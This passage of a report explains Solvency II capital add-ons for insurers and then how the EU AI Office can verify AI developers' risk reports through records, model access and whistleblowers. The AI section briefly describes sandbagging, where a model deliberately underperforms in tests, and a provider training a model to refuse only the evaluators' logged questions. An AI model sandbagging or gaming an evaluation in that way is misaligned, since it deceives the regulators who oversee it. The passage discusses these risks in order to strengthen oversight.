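The size of the add-on can vary widely. If an insurer does not check its claims reserves properly, the supervisor might estimate how large an error could go unnoticed and base the add-on on that. If the whole ORSA is unreliable, there may be no sensible loss estimate to start from, and the supervisor then has to set an amount for risks that neither it nor the insurer has measured. Comparing earlier cases can make add-ons more consistent, but professional secrecy limits what a supervisor can reveal about those cases, so an insurer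 may find it hard to check whether its own add-on is consistent with them.

### What an add-on does to the solvency ratio

Under Article 37(5), the SCR including the add-on replaces the old SCR. Own funds stay the same, apart from the effect on the risk margin described below, so the ratio of own funds to SCR falls.

| Insurer with own funds of €320 million | Add-on | Total SCR | Solvency ratio |
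|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No add-on | €0 | €200m | 160% |
| Risk-profile add-on from the flood example | €24m | €224m | about 143% |
| Governance add-on equal to 30% of the total SCR | about €86m | about €286m | 112% |

The last row expresses the add-on as a share, *s*, of the total SCR including the add-on. The original €200 million is then 1 − *s* of the total, so for a share of 30% the total is €200 million ÷ 0.7, or about €286 million. The new ratio is the old one multiplied by 1 − *s*, or 160% × 0.7 = 112%. An add-on of 30% of the *original* SCR would be only €60 million and would leave a ratio of about 123%. The 30% is an illustration, as the rules prescribe no such percentage.

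This insurer could absorb an add-on of up to €120 million before its ratio fell below 100%. An insurer with the same SCR but own funds of €220 million starts at 110%, and the €24 million add-on alone takes it to about 98%, €4 million short of its new requirement.

From that point, the law treats the shortfall much like one caused by a bad year. Under Article 138 of the directive, the insurer must inform its supervisor immediately and submit a realistic recovery plan within two months. It has six months to restore compliance, which the supervisor can extend by three. It can do this by raising capital or by reducing its risks, for example by buying more reinsurance or selling fewer policies. The supervisor can allow up to seven more years if EIOPA declares an exceptional adverse situation affecting much of the market, but one insurer's flawed flood figure would not qualify.

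Falling below a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement, triggers a faster procedure. According to the amended directive on EUR-Lex, the insurer then has one month to submit a short-term finance scheme and three months to restore compliance, both counted from when it first noticed the shortfall. If these steps are not enough, the supervisor can take any further proportionate measures needed to protect policyholders.

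An add-on would affect many insurers well before their solvency ratio fell to 100%. A company that has promised shareholders a ratio of at least 150% would miss its target in the flood example and might have to cut its dividend. Investors could also react to the €24 million add-on for flood risk, which they could learn about without seeing the deficient ORSA. Under the revised Article 51, which applies from 2027, an insurer's annual solvency report must show any add-on separately and give concise information on the supervisor's justification.

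### The effect on the risk margin

A risk-profile add-on can also reduce the ratio by lowering own funds. An insurer's technical provisions include a "risk margin" on top of the expected cost of future claims. This margin represents the cost of holding enough capital to support existing policies until they end. If the SCR rises, that cost can rise too, increasing provisions and reducing own funds.

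Leaving out discounting, the calculation is roughly:

risk margin = cost-of-capital rate × (SCR in year 1 + SCR in year 2 + ...)

Directive (EU) 2025/2 sets the rate at 4.75% from 30 January 2027. Suppose the €24 million add-on concerns only risks that count towards the risk margin, and the insurer expects the extra risk to last the five years its policies have left to run. The risk margin would rise by €24 million × 4.75% × 5, or €5.7 million. Own funds would fall to €314.3 million and the ratio to about 140%, compared with the 143% in the table.

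This slightly overstates the effect, because the new rules also give later years less weight. EIOPA's *Final Report on RTS on simplified calculation of the risk margin* (2026) describes this "lambda factor" as a way to reduce the margin for long-term liabilities and make it less sensitive to interest rates.

Governance add-ons do not have this second effect, because Article 37(5) excludes them from the SCR that insurers use to calculate the risk margin. This is probably because the risk margin is meant to reflect what another insurer would need to take over the policies. That insurer would take on the flood risk but not the first insurer's board, which failed to discuss it. So the insurer in the last row of the table keeps its €320 million of own funds and its ratio of 112%.

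### How an insurer gets an add-on removed

The supervisor must tell the insurer that it intends to set an add-on, explain why, and give a deadline to respond. It must consider the response before it decides. The insurer can use its response to correct the supervisor's figures, argue that a new reinsurance contract has closed the gap, or show that it has nearly finished fixing the deficiencies.

The final decision must be detailed enough for the insurer to understand what it has to do to get the add-on removed. It states the reasons, the amount, the method of calculation and the starting date. Where relevant, it also sets a deadline for fixing the deficiencies. For governance add-ons and those that concern an internal model, the supervisor must make sure that the insurer makes every effort to fix the deficiencies, and can demand progress reports.

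An add-on has no fixed end date. The supervisor must review it at least once a year and remove it when the insurer has remedied the deficiencies that led to it. The European Commission's procedural rules also require a review whenever the circumstances change materially. After a review, the supervisor can keep the add-on, change its amount or remove it, and must notify the insurer of any change without delay.

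The remedy depends on the kind of add-on. An insurer with a governance add-on can get it removed by fixing the ORSA, provided that the new process works in practice and the other failings have also been fixed. Supervisors would be wise to ask for more than a new document, since the Swedish survey found that insurers' policies often looked better than their assessments.

A better ORSA will not by itself remove the flood add-on. The insurer has to change the risk or the way it calculates the SCR, for example by reinsuring its exposure in the river valley or by getting approval for an internal model that includes the concentration. If new reinsurance reduced the modified SCR from €224 million to €206 million, the gap would shrink to 3%, and the supervisor would have good grounds to remove the add-on.

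An add-on for a subsidiary of an insurance group also gives the group's supervisor a reason to check whether the group's own capital requirement is too low. Under the group rules in EIOPA's online rulebook, the supervisor can then set an add-on at group level, and the main provisions of Article 37 apply to it too.

### Adjustments to the value of liabilities

Case (d) follows a different calculation. Some life insurers may value long-term liabilities at a higher interest rate under Solvency II's matching adjustment or volatility adjustment. Others use transitional measures for contracts they sold before 2016. A higher interest rate lowers the present value of future payments, so these measures can increase own funds as well as change the SCR.

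Under Article 284 of the European Commission's regulation, the add-on equals the fall in own funds plus the rise in the SCR that would result if the adjustment fitted the insurer's actual position. If own funds would fall from €320 million to €305 million and the SCR would rise from €200 million to €206 million, the add-on is €15 million + €6 million = €21 million. It reduces the insurer's surplus above its requirement from €120 million to €99 million, the same surplus it would have with a properly fitting adjustment.

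An ORSA can also be deficient in how it treats the volatility adjustment. From 2027, an insurer that uses this adjustment must assess in its ORSA how significantly its risks differ from the adjustment's assumptions. But according to EIOPA's *Assessment of a significant deviation as regards adjustments*, if the insurer needed approval to use the adjustment, the supervisor can set a capital add-on only if the mismatch is temporary and does not justify withdrawing that approval.

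### What changes in 2027

The Solvency II review leaves most of these rules unchanged. In the chapter on add-ons, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) changes only the paragraph on approval of the volatility adjustment. The 10% and 15% thresholds and the six-month limit remain. The regulation was published in February 2026 as Regulation 2026/269, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026).

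Changes to the standard formula could matter more in practice. The same regulation updates the parameters for natural catastrophes to reflect climate research and recent disasters. If the formula's flood charge rises for our insurer, its current SCR will move closer to the modified SCR and the add-on could shrink. The insurer would hold about as much capital as before, but the standard formula would require more of it.

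The European Parliament and Council also amended the directive's list of what supervisors must review. The list already included the ORSA, and the amendment adds a reference to the "fit and proper" requirements, which concern the competence and good repute of the people who run an insurer. The amendment does not make a deficient ORSA a separate ground for a capital add-on.

If EIOPA makes its proposed deletions, supervisors will have less written guidance for deciding how far an insurer falls short. Hadjistyllis warns that deleting guidance that fills real gaps could lead supervisors to diverge. Such differences could be hard to detect for governance add-ons, which have no numerical threshold.

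Article 37 also gains a fifth case, for insurers that would breach their SCR without the transitional measures. If such an insurer fails to submit its plan for phasing the measures out, or the required annual progress report, the supervisor can set an add-on proportionate to the resulting risks. Lawmakers created no equivalent for an insurer that fails to submit its ORSA. The supervisor would still have to order the insurer to submit it, or show that the failure meets the conditions for a governance add-on.

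## How often are capital add-ons used, and with what effect?

Supervisors rarely use capital add-ons. At the end of 2020, nine of the 2,447 insurers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had one, and only two of these were for bad governance. Add-ons are often large, but most correct a mismatch between an unusual insurer and the standard formula. An insurer with a weak ORSA therefore has little reason to expect one. It might still fear one, but that is harder to establish.

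### The count by country and legal ground

Twenty insurers had an add-on at the end of 2016 (William Fry, *EIOPA Publishes First Report on the Use of Capital Add-ons*, 2018). The number rose to 23 in 2017 (EIOPA, *Report on the Use of Capital Add-ons During 2017*, 2018), then fell to 21 in 2018 (EIOPA, *Report on the Use of Capital Add-ons During 2018*, 2019), 19 in 2019 (EIOPA, January 2021) and nine in 2020 (EIOPA, November 2021). *EIOPAによる資本アドオンの使用に関する2020年報告書の公表* (中村, 2021), a Japanese summary of the last report, gives the breakdown for 2019 and 2020.

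| Insurers with an add-on | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom | 15 | 14 | 12 | 9 | not counted |
| France | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ireland | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finland | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyprus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
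| Hungary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total without the UK** | **5** | **9** | **9** | **10** | **9** |
| **Total with the UK** | **20** | **23** | **21** | **19** | **not counted** |

Nearly all of the fall from 19 to nine comes from Brexit, because EIOPA left British insurers out of the 2020 figures. Without the UK, the number rose from five to nine in 2017 and then hardly changed.

Capital add-ons are rare. In 2018, 21 of 2,819 insurers had one, or about 0.7%. In 2020, the share was about 0.4%, excluding the UK.

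Add-ons appear to have been around six times as common among UK insurers as elsewhere. The number of insurers in EIOPA's data fell from 2,816 in 2019 to 2,447 in 2020, which suggests that the UK had very roughly 370. Nine add-ons among 370 insurers is about 2.4%. The standard formula may have fitted British insurers unusually badly, or the British supervisor may have been more willing to act when the fit was poor.

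Governance add-ons are a small minority:

| Legal ground in Article 37 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019, without UK | 2020, without UK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (a) Standard formula does not fit | 19 | 19 | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| (b) Internal model does not fit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Governance | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (d) Adjustments to liabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two governance add-ons among 2,447 insurers is one for about every 1,200 insurers. That rate overstates the risk to an insurer with a poor ORSA, since a governance add-on can concern something else. EIOPA gives only one example for 2018, an insurer that lacked control over the expenses of a branch in another country. It also mentions an add-on calculated as a percentage of a foreign branch's premiums, possibly in the same case. If so, the supervisor had no formula for governance add-ons and used a simple measure of the branch's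 size instead.

Supervisors can also set add-ons for whole insurance groups, but they have done so even less often. They had four in place in 2016, six in 2017 and three in 2018, nearly all of them in the UK. In 2020, without the UK, there were none.

EIOPA now publishes the figures for 2017 to 2024 in a dashboard and a spreadsheet. The dashboard excludes the UK from every year, so its totals for the early years are much lower than those in the original reports. According to the dashboard, one non-life insurer had an add-on in 2021 on two grounds, a poor fit with the standard formula and bad governance. An insurer that overlooked a large risk because its ORSA was seriously deficient could receive an add-on on both grounds, but the dashboard does not describe what went wrong in the 2021 case.

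The number of insurers has kept falling, and figures from EIOPA (2025) imply that about 2,320 remained in 2024. Supervisors would have needed 23 add-ons to cover even 1% of them, more than twice as many as in 2020.

### Rare but large

In 2017, add-ons made up between 1% and 83% of the total SCR of the insurers that had them. Among those using the standard formula, the average was 30%. EIOPA calculated this average by dividing their combined add-ons by their combined SCRs, so large insurers count for more than small ones.

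An add-on that makes up 30% of an insurer's total capital requirement raises the requirement by 43% from its level without the add-on, and one that makes up 83% makes it nearly six times as high. In 2017, one add-on exceeded €1 billion, two were between €100 million and €700 million, and the rest were below €100 million.

The pooled share was 32% in 2018, 38% in 2019 and 25% in 2020, when the UK was no longer included. In 2020, individual add-ons ranged from 1% to 86%, and all but one raised the insurer's SCR by at least 10%. Together, though, add-ons came to less than 0.1% of the combined SCR of all insurers on the standard formula.

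According to EIOPA, the highest percentage add-ons in 2018 applied to niche insurers that cover war or pharmaceutical liability, catastrophe risks that the standard formula does not capture. The largest add-ons should therefore not be read as the harshest penalties. 中村 names one of these insurers, the Norwegian Shipowners' Mutual War Risks Insurance Association. In 2020, its SCR was $386 million, of which $270 million was an add-on for war, piracy and terrorism. Without the add-on, its SCR would have been $116 million, with little or nothing for the war risks it exists to insure.

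Of the 20 insurers that had a capital add-on in 2016, 18 still had one in 2017. Add-ons probably last partly because a standard formula that does not fit an insurer one year will still not fit it the next. EIOPA took their persistence as a sign that add-ons are a good way to adjust the SCR where other measures, such as developing an internal model, are not suitable.

### Why supervisors hold back

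EIOPA has asked national supervisors about their use of capital add-ons every year. In its report on 2017, it suggested that add-ons have a negative image, which discourages supervisors from using them, and that deciding to impose an add-on and calculating its size both require a lot of judgement. The directive adds to this reluctance by describing an add-on, in a recital, as a "measure of last resort", for use when other measures are ineffective or inappropriate.

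EIOPA interprets "exceptional" as referring to the situation of the individual insurer, not as limiting how many add-ons a supervisor can set. If 50 insurers in one country met the conditions, the supervisor could set 50 add-ons. The Italian supervisor has written the same interpretation into a regulation (IVASS, 2021).

Some supervisors instead said they saw little need for add-ons because insurers in their countries had plenty of capital. EIOPA rejected this argument, which seems right, because the SCR is supposed to measure risk regardless of how much capital an insurer has. In the earlier flood example, correcting the SCR would lower the insurer's solvency ratio from 160% to about 143%. The insurer is safe at either ratio, but without the add-on it would publish the wrong one and mislead investors comparing it with a competitor.

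Practical obstacles may limit the use of add-ons more than the law's wording does. Supervisors told EIOPA that they needed a huge amount of data to justify an add-on and that an insurer might challenge it in court. The previous report had listed scarce staff and lack of experience as obstacles. Inexperience is hard to fix if a supervisor never sets an add-on.

Having a formal policy on capital add-ons does not seem to make supervisors much more likely to use them. Six supervisors had such a policy in 2017 and eight had one by 2020, but only three of those eight had an add-on in place.

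In the survey on 2018, some supervisors believed that they should have set further add-ons to protect policyholders but had not because the process was too complex. EIOPA concluded that simplifying the process would allow better use of add-ons. It did not report how many were missing, so the number of insurers that met the conditions for an add-on could be slightly or far above the official count.

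### Add-ons that insurers set for themselves

Some insurers also added an amount to their own SCR without any decision by the supervisor. EIOPA found five of these "self-imposed" add-ons in 2017 and three in 2018, in two countries each year, and left them out of its statistics.

EIOPA gave two possible explanations for why an insurer holds extra capital. The insurer may be prudent and want to hold more than its SCR, even though the SCR already meets the legal standard. Or the supervisor should have considered a formal add-on but avoided it for the reasons above. In its next report, EIOPA described how the second case can happen. The supervisor and the insurer discuss the gap, the supervisor decides that a formal add-on is too difficult, and the insurer agrees to hold a specific extra amount.

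The difference matters when the insurer loses money. Suppose the flood insurer, with an SCR of €200 million, informally agrees to hold another €24 million, and its own funds later fall to €215 million. With a formal add-on, its requirement would be €224 million, so it would be in breach and would have to submit a recovery plan. With a self-imposed add-on, its requirement is still €200 million and its ratio is 107.5%, so it has broken its informal agreement without breaching the SCR.

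EIOPA therefore wants supervisors to make genuine add-ons formal. If an insurer is merely being cautious, EIOPA says the extra amount belongs in the ORSA, as part of the insurer's overall solvency needs. In 2017 it welcomed such caution and objected only to the name. A year later it wanted insurers to stop adding these amounts to the SCR, though they could still hold the capital.

Self-imposed add-ons also make the official series less reliable. The Dutch supervisor had add-ons on two groups in 2017, but EIOPA dropped both from the 2018 count because they had become self-imposed. It treated two Italian group add-ons the same way. Someone who reads only the totals might think that four groups had solved their problems.

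### Is it a threat that works?

A supervisor could defend these low numbers by arguing that the threat of an add-on is enough. An insurer that repairs its governance as soon as the supervisor mentions extra capital won't appear in the count of add-ons.

Some evidence supports the argument. EIOPA reported that early discussions with supervisors had led some insurers to set a prudent margin, and that two supervisors had set governance add-ons in 2017 and removed them before the end of the year. The insurers with those add-ons evidently satisfied their supervisors within months, whereas most of the add-ons from 2016 stayed in place for at least another year.

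In those two cases supervisors actually set the add-ons, so the cases are at best evidence that imposing a governance add-on can make an insurer fix problems faster. Even that is uncertain, because a quick repair could mean that an order alone would have been enough. EIOPA did not publish what was wrong, how large the add-ons were, or whether the insurers had started repairs beforehand. It is also unclear whether these are the two governance add-ons in its table for 2017 or two others.

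Supervisors' statements suggest that the threat of an add-on does not explain most of the rarity. Supervisors admitted that they had not set add-ons they thought necessary, which they would have had no reason to do if insurers were fixing everything in advance. Three supervisors also said that they had intended to set an add-on in 2018 but then dropped the idea. The reasons given in EIOPA's report are that a deviation from the standard formula proved insignificant and that an insurer's dispute over a huge potential tax bill was resolved. Neither reason involves an insurer improving its risk management under pressure.

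No Swedish insurer appears in EIOPA's figures on capital add-ons for 2016 to 2020. Yet Finansinspektionen tried in 2019 to calm Swedish insurers' worries about extra capital, which suggests that they took the threat seriously. Many of their comparisons with the standard formula were weak, so the fear may only have made them less willing to look for differences.

On this evidence, the threat of an add-on probably prevents some add-ons, but supervisors' reluctance seems to be the larger reason so few are imposed. Supervisors could settle the question by recording how often they warn an insurer that an add-on is likely and what the insurer does next. EIOPA could then count the cases in which a warning was enough, which current data don't show.

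### Two German cases

Germany has a rare example of a governance add-on where the insurer is publicly named. On 31 May 2023, BaFin imposed an add-on on the life insurer SIGNAL IDUNA Lebensversicherung after an inspection found deficiencies in its IT, and ordered the company to fix them within a set period (BaFin, 2023). The decisions became final on 13 November 2023, and BaFin published them two weeks later.

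BaFin's notice shows that a failing in one part of an insurer's organisation can be enough for an add-on. BaFin does not criticise the insurer's ORSA in the notice. It describes the defects only in general terms and does not give the deadline for fixing them or the size of the add-on.

BaFin issued the add-on and the repair order together, whereas in the Danish case they were five days apart. BaFin did not publish its reasoning, but it presumably expected an order alone to be too slow, which is plausible for repairs to an insurer's IT.

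The closest public example of BaFin criticizing a self-assessment concerns a bank, Standard Chartered Bank AG in Frankfurt. A special audit in early 2025 found defects there, including in how the bank made loans and how it determined its "risk-bearing capacity". This is a bank's own assessment of whether it has enough capital for its risks, which roughly corresponds to the central question in an ORSA. According to FX News Group's *German regulator orders Standard Chartered Bank AG to ensure proper business organization*, BaFin ordered the bank to fix the defects and to hold additional capital until it did. Both measures became binding at the end of 2025.

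The legal basis was the German Banking Act, so the case sets no precedent for Article 37. There were also problems with lending, and it is not known how much of the required capital was due to the poor self-assessment. Still, the case clearly shows a supervisor demanding capital partly because a firm's process for judging its own capital needs was unsound.

BaFin also imposed additional capital requirements on Tradegate AG in Berlin, another firm under banking law. FX News Group's *German regulator imposes additional capital requirements on Tradegate AG* reports defects in areas including risk management, controls and internal audit. Comparable BaFin notices about insurers seem scarce, and SIGNAL IDUNA's may be the only one.

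### When the public finds out

Until the end of 2020, the directive allowed countries to exempt insurers from disclosing add-ons separately, and 22 of the 31 countries in the European Economic Area had used this option by the time of the first report. Two insurers in one country disclosed theirs for 2017 anyway and gave the reasons. EIOPA praised them for helping to demystify add-ons.

The exemption from disclosing capital add-ons has expired. According to 中村, most insurers first had to disclose them in the annual solvency reports they published in 2022. Of the nine insurers with an add-on in 2020, seven already disclosed it in their reports for that year, one left it out, and one published no report because it was in liquidation.

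National supervisors must also publish the number of add-ons, their average size and their distribution, without naming the insurers. Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA, includes these figures in its *Statistical data under Solvency II*, which covers four years at a time. In a country with only one add-on, the average is that insurer's figure, and a reader could probably identify the insurer from the companies' annual reports.

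EIOPA expects disclosure to encourage better risk management and bring the SCR closer to insurers' actual risks. An insurer that has to explain a governance add-on to its investors and brokers has an extra reason to avoid one. But publicity also makes imposing an add-on a more serious step for supervisors, who already hesitate because of its bad image. The annual report can also appear many months after the decision, when the insurer may have already repaired the defect. If the supervisor removes the add-on before the end of the year, as happened twice in 2017, the year-end SCR will not include it.

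## How can the Commission check an AI developer's risk report?

The European Commission can question an AI provider about its model report, demand the records behind it and test the model itself. It can also hear about problems from outside scientists, from companies that build on the model, and from the provider's own staff. The legal powers are broad, and a provider that obstructs their use risks a fine. But the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had only 36 people when the powers took effect in August 2026. Even a well-staffed unit would probably fail to catch some false or mistaken reports.

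In the earlier example, a provider's model report states that no tester got working help with a dangerous pathogen. The AI Office wants to know whether the statement is true and whether the testers tried hard enough.

### Talking first

The AI Office usually starts with "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as a first tool of choice for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. The Office held these dialogues during the year before it could compel providers to act, and it planned to intensify them afterwards. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls the supervision of that first year very cooperative.

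In the pathogen case, the Office might ask the testers how many attempts they made at each question and what they would have counted as "working help". If the report was only badly written, one meeting could clarify it. The testers might also learn something that improves their next evaluation.

A dialogue is less useful with a provider that wants to mislead. The Act attaches its explicit warning about fines for misleading information to formal requests, so a vague answer in a meeting carries less legal risk.

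The Act also lets the Office start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before formally requesting information or access to a model. BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to make this step compulsory before any request for access, arguing that a provider's existing documents might already answer its questions (BSA, 2026). The step remained optional, which seems right for the hardest cases, since a compulsory dialogue would give a provider with something to hide more time to prepare.

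### Demanding the records

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information needed to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). The additional information is probably more useful for checking whether a report is true, because the provider chose what to put in the report.

The Code's minimum of five random samples from each evaluation can easily miss a rare problem. If the model gave dangerous help in 2% of the test answers, five random samples would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of those answers (1 − 0.98^5), while 200 samples would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200). The Commission could use Article 91 to request 200 samples or the complete log.

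A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Specifying the information protects providers from open-ended demands, but it also requires officials to know what to ask for. They could request every attempt in the pathogen evaluation, including those the testers left out of the score, but they would first have to realise that testers sometimes leave attempts out. A sensible first request would be for a list of every evaluation the provider started, including any it abandoned.

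A provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they submit. Otherwise, it could give its lawyers an incomplete summary, let them submit it in good faith, and blame them when the full log emerged. The provider therefore has good reason to have the people who ran the tests read the answer before it is submitted.

Christoph (2026), citing the Commission's guidelines, writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that providers that have not signed the Code can expect more of these requests, and more detailed ones. Christoph sees this as an incentive to sign. Mätzler reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

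Even a complete and honest answer may not be enough. If the testers asked each question only once, the log will contain no successes, however thoroughly the Commission reads it, and someone has to run more tests.

### Testing the model

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office run its own tests of a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of national representatives. The Office can do this to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do this to investigate EU-level systemic risks from one of the most advanced models, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

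The second ground does not require the Office to ask for documents first. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, wanted the Commission to state that access to a model is a last resort. The Commission did not include this in its detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which require only that the access be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

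The Commission has to set out in a decision what access it wants, how the provider must give it and by when. It can demand several kinds:

- **Access through an API**, the interface that business customers use. Evaluators send the model questions and read its answers.
- **Model weights**, the numbers that the model learned in training. With these, evaluators can examine what happens inside the model or train it further to bring out abilities it does not normally show.
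- **Source code and hosting infrastructure**, which could help evaluators check that they are testing the same set-up that customers use.
- **The system state**, which evaluators can inspect and modify while they interact with the model.

The Commission can also demand every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can demand more, because access under the regulation "may include but is not limited to" employee access.

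The decision can set a minimum speed at which the provider's system must accept evaluators' attempts. Making 50,000 attempts would take about five weeks at one a minute, but a little over eight hours at 100 a minute. Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

Deeper access matters because an answer through an API can be ambiguous. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites the testing organisation METR, which evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and warned that its set-up was not robust to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, argues that evaluators could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

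Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous questions, gives real help with 10, tries and fails on 30, and refuses the other 60. A provider could report that the model succeeded on 10%, or count refusals as successes and report that it might be capable of up to 70%. OpenAI counted refusals as successes for its GPT-6 Astra model, which is the more cautious choice. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that OpenAI was not required to present this as a choice.

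An evaluator could narrow the range by testing a version of the model without its safety training. Uuk asked the Commission to state that its access covers such versions as well as the finished product. The final regulation does not mention them, but its list of access types is not exhaustive, so the Commission could probably demand access to them.

### What providers objected to

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026, and the trade associations objected to much of it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quoted the draft at length, so readers can see some of what changed.

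| | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, with "not limited to" |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Provider may have to disable logging |
| Provider's view of the outside experts | No formal way to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
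| Sharing data in real time | Commission sets the method | Commission sets the method, but may first ask the provider for proposals |
| Time to answer preliminary findings before a fine | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

Providers gained some procedural rights but very few concessions on access to the model itself. They have 21 days to answer preliminary findings, which partly meets CCIA Europe's request for at least four weeks, and they can request an extension. The Commission kept the provisions on access to source code and weights and on modifying the system state, all of which BSA had wanted it to delete.

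BSA's best argument was about the risk of the model's weights being stolen. A thief can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and governments otherwise expect developers to guard the weights closely. BSA also noted that the Code lets signatories give outside evaluators access in other ways, such as through an API or on the provider's premises. It warned that governments with weaker security or worse intentions might demand the same access as the Commission.

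The model's weights could be stolen, but the risk depends on how evaluators access them. The regulation lets the Commission demand access without requiring it to take a copy, so evaluators could work on the provider's own secure machines, where a leak is less likely. The Commission would be wise to do this by default, particularly while it has little experience protecting such valuable files.

The dispute over logging is harder to settle. If a provider can see the Commission's questions, it can adapt the model to them. For example, it could train the next version to refuse those particular pathogen questions, and the Office would get a reassuring result even though the model still answers similar ones. Uuk supported the power to switch off logging for this reason.

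CCIA Europe replied that providers need logs for security, and that Article 55 obliges them to protect their models against cyberattack. BSA added that without logs a provider cannot verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose, and suggested a jointly agreed logging protocol. The final text still allows a similar arrangement, because the Commission can have logging disabled only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider could, for example, record who connected and how much data left its systems, but not what the evaluators typed.

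One practical objection that went unanswered is that many providers run their models on other companies' cloud servers and may have no right to give the Commission access to them. BSA proposed that the Commission deal directly with the hosting company in such cases. The regulation refers only to the infrastructure used for hosting the model, whoever owns it.

### Who can test on the Commission's behalf

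The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. The choice matters because few people can test these models well, and many of them have worked for the companies that make the models.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for it. It must also consider contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It only has to take these ties into account, so a consultant who worked for a rival eight months ago is not automatically excluded. Once appointed, an expert must remain independent until the work ends.

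Other EU agencies are stricter. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency generally excludes experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. He thought applying the same rule to AI immediately would leave too few experts, so he proposed letting people come directly from AI companies until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that. He also wanted to bar evaluators from taking a job with a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, in case they went easy on a future employer, but the Commission did not include that bar.

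A provider that objects to an expert must submit observations that "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. The Commission may then end the appointment. CCIA Europe had also objected to appointing scientific panel members as experts, since the panel's job includes issuing alerts about models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Commission to relieve a panel member appointed as an expert of a current panel task if the evaluation could compromise that task. But the rule does not clearly stop a member who voted for an alert about a model from then evaluating that model.

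### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The Office needs some reason to doubt a report before it spends months testing a model. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can provide one by issuing a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. An alert on the second ground could reveal a provider that has never written a model report.

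An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to request information, test the model or demand changes. It can also close the alert without acting.

The panel can ask for a provider's documents, but only through the Office. At least a third of the members must support the request, and the Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel will therefore depend heavily on published research and its members' own tests. With these, it may find it easier to detect a dangerous model than a false statement in a confidential report.

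Companies that build their own AI systems on a provider's model can submit complaints under Article 89. A company that runs a chatbot for chemistry students, for example, might notice that users regularly get around a filter that the provider describes as reliable. The company could send its evidence to the Office, which could compare it with the model report, even if the company did not know what the report contains.

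The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints. Uuk worries that a provider could retaliate by raising prices, degrading the service or cutting off the company that complained. He asked the Commission to state explicitly that the complainant's identity is confidential, but the final regulation has no such provision. A provider might also guess who complained if the complaint describes a product that only one customer runs, such as a chatbot for chemistry students.

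Ordinary users cannot use this channel. The European Commission's general complaint form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. An independent researcher who finds a way around the same filter would have to interest the panel in the finding or contact the Office informally.

If a developer knowingly files a false report, the best source of evidence is likely to be someone who works there. In November 2025, the Commission opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Whistleblowers can report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower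 Tool*.

In the pathogen case, a tester could tell the Office that the model did help on three occasions, and name the dates. The Office could then use Article 91 to demand the records for those days. The provider would have to hand them over or risk a fine, and it might not know why the Office had asked.

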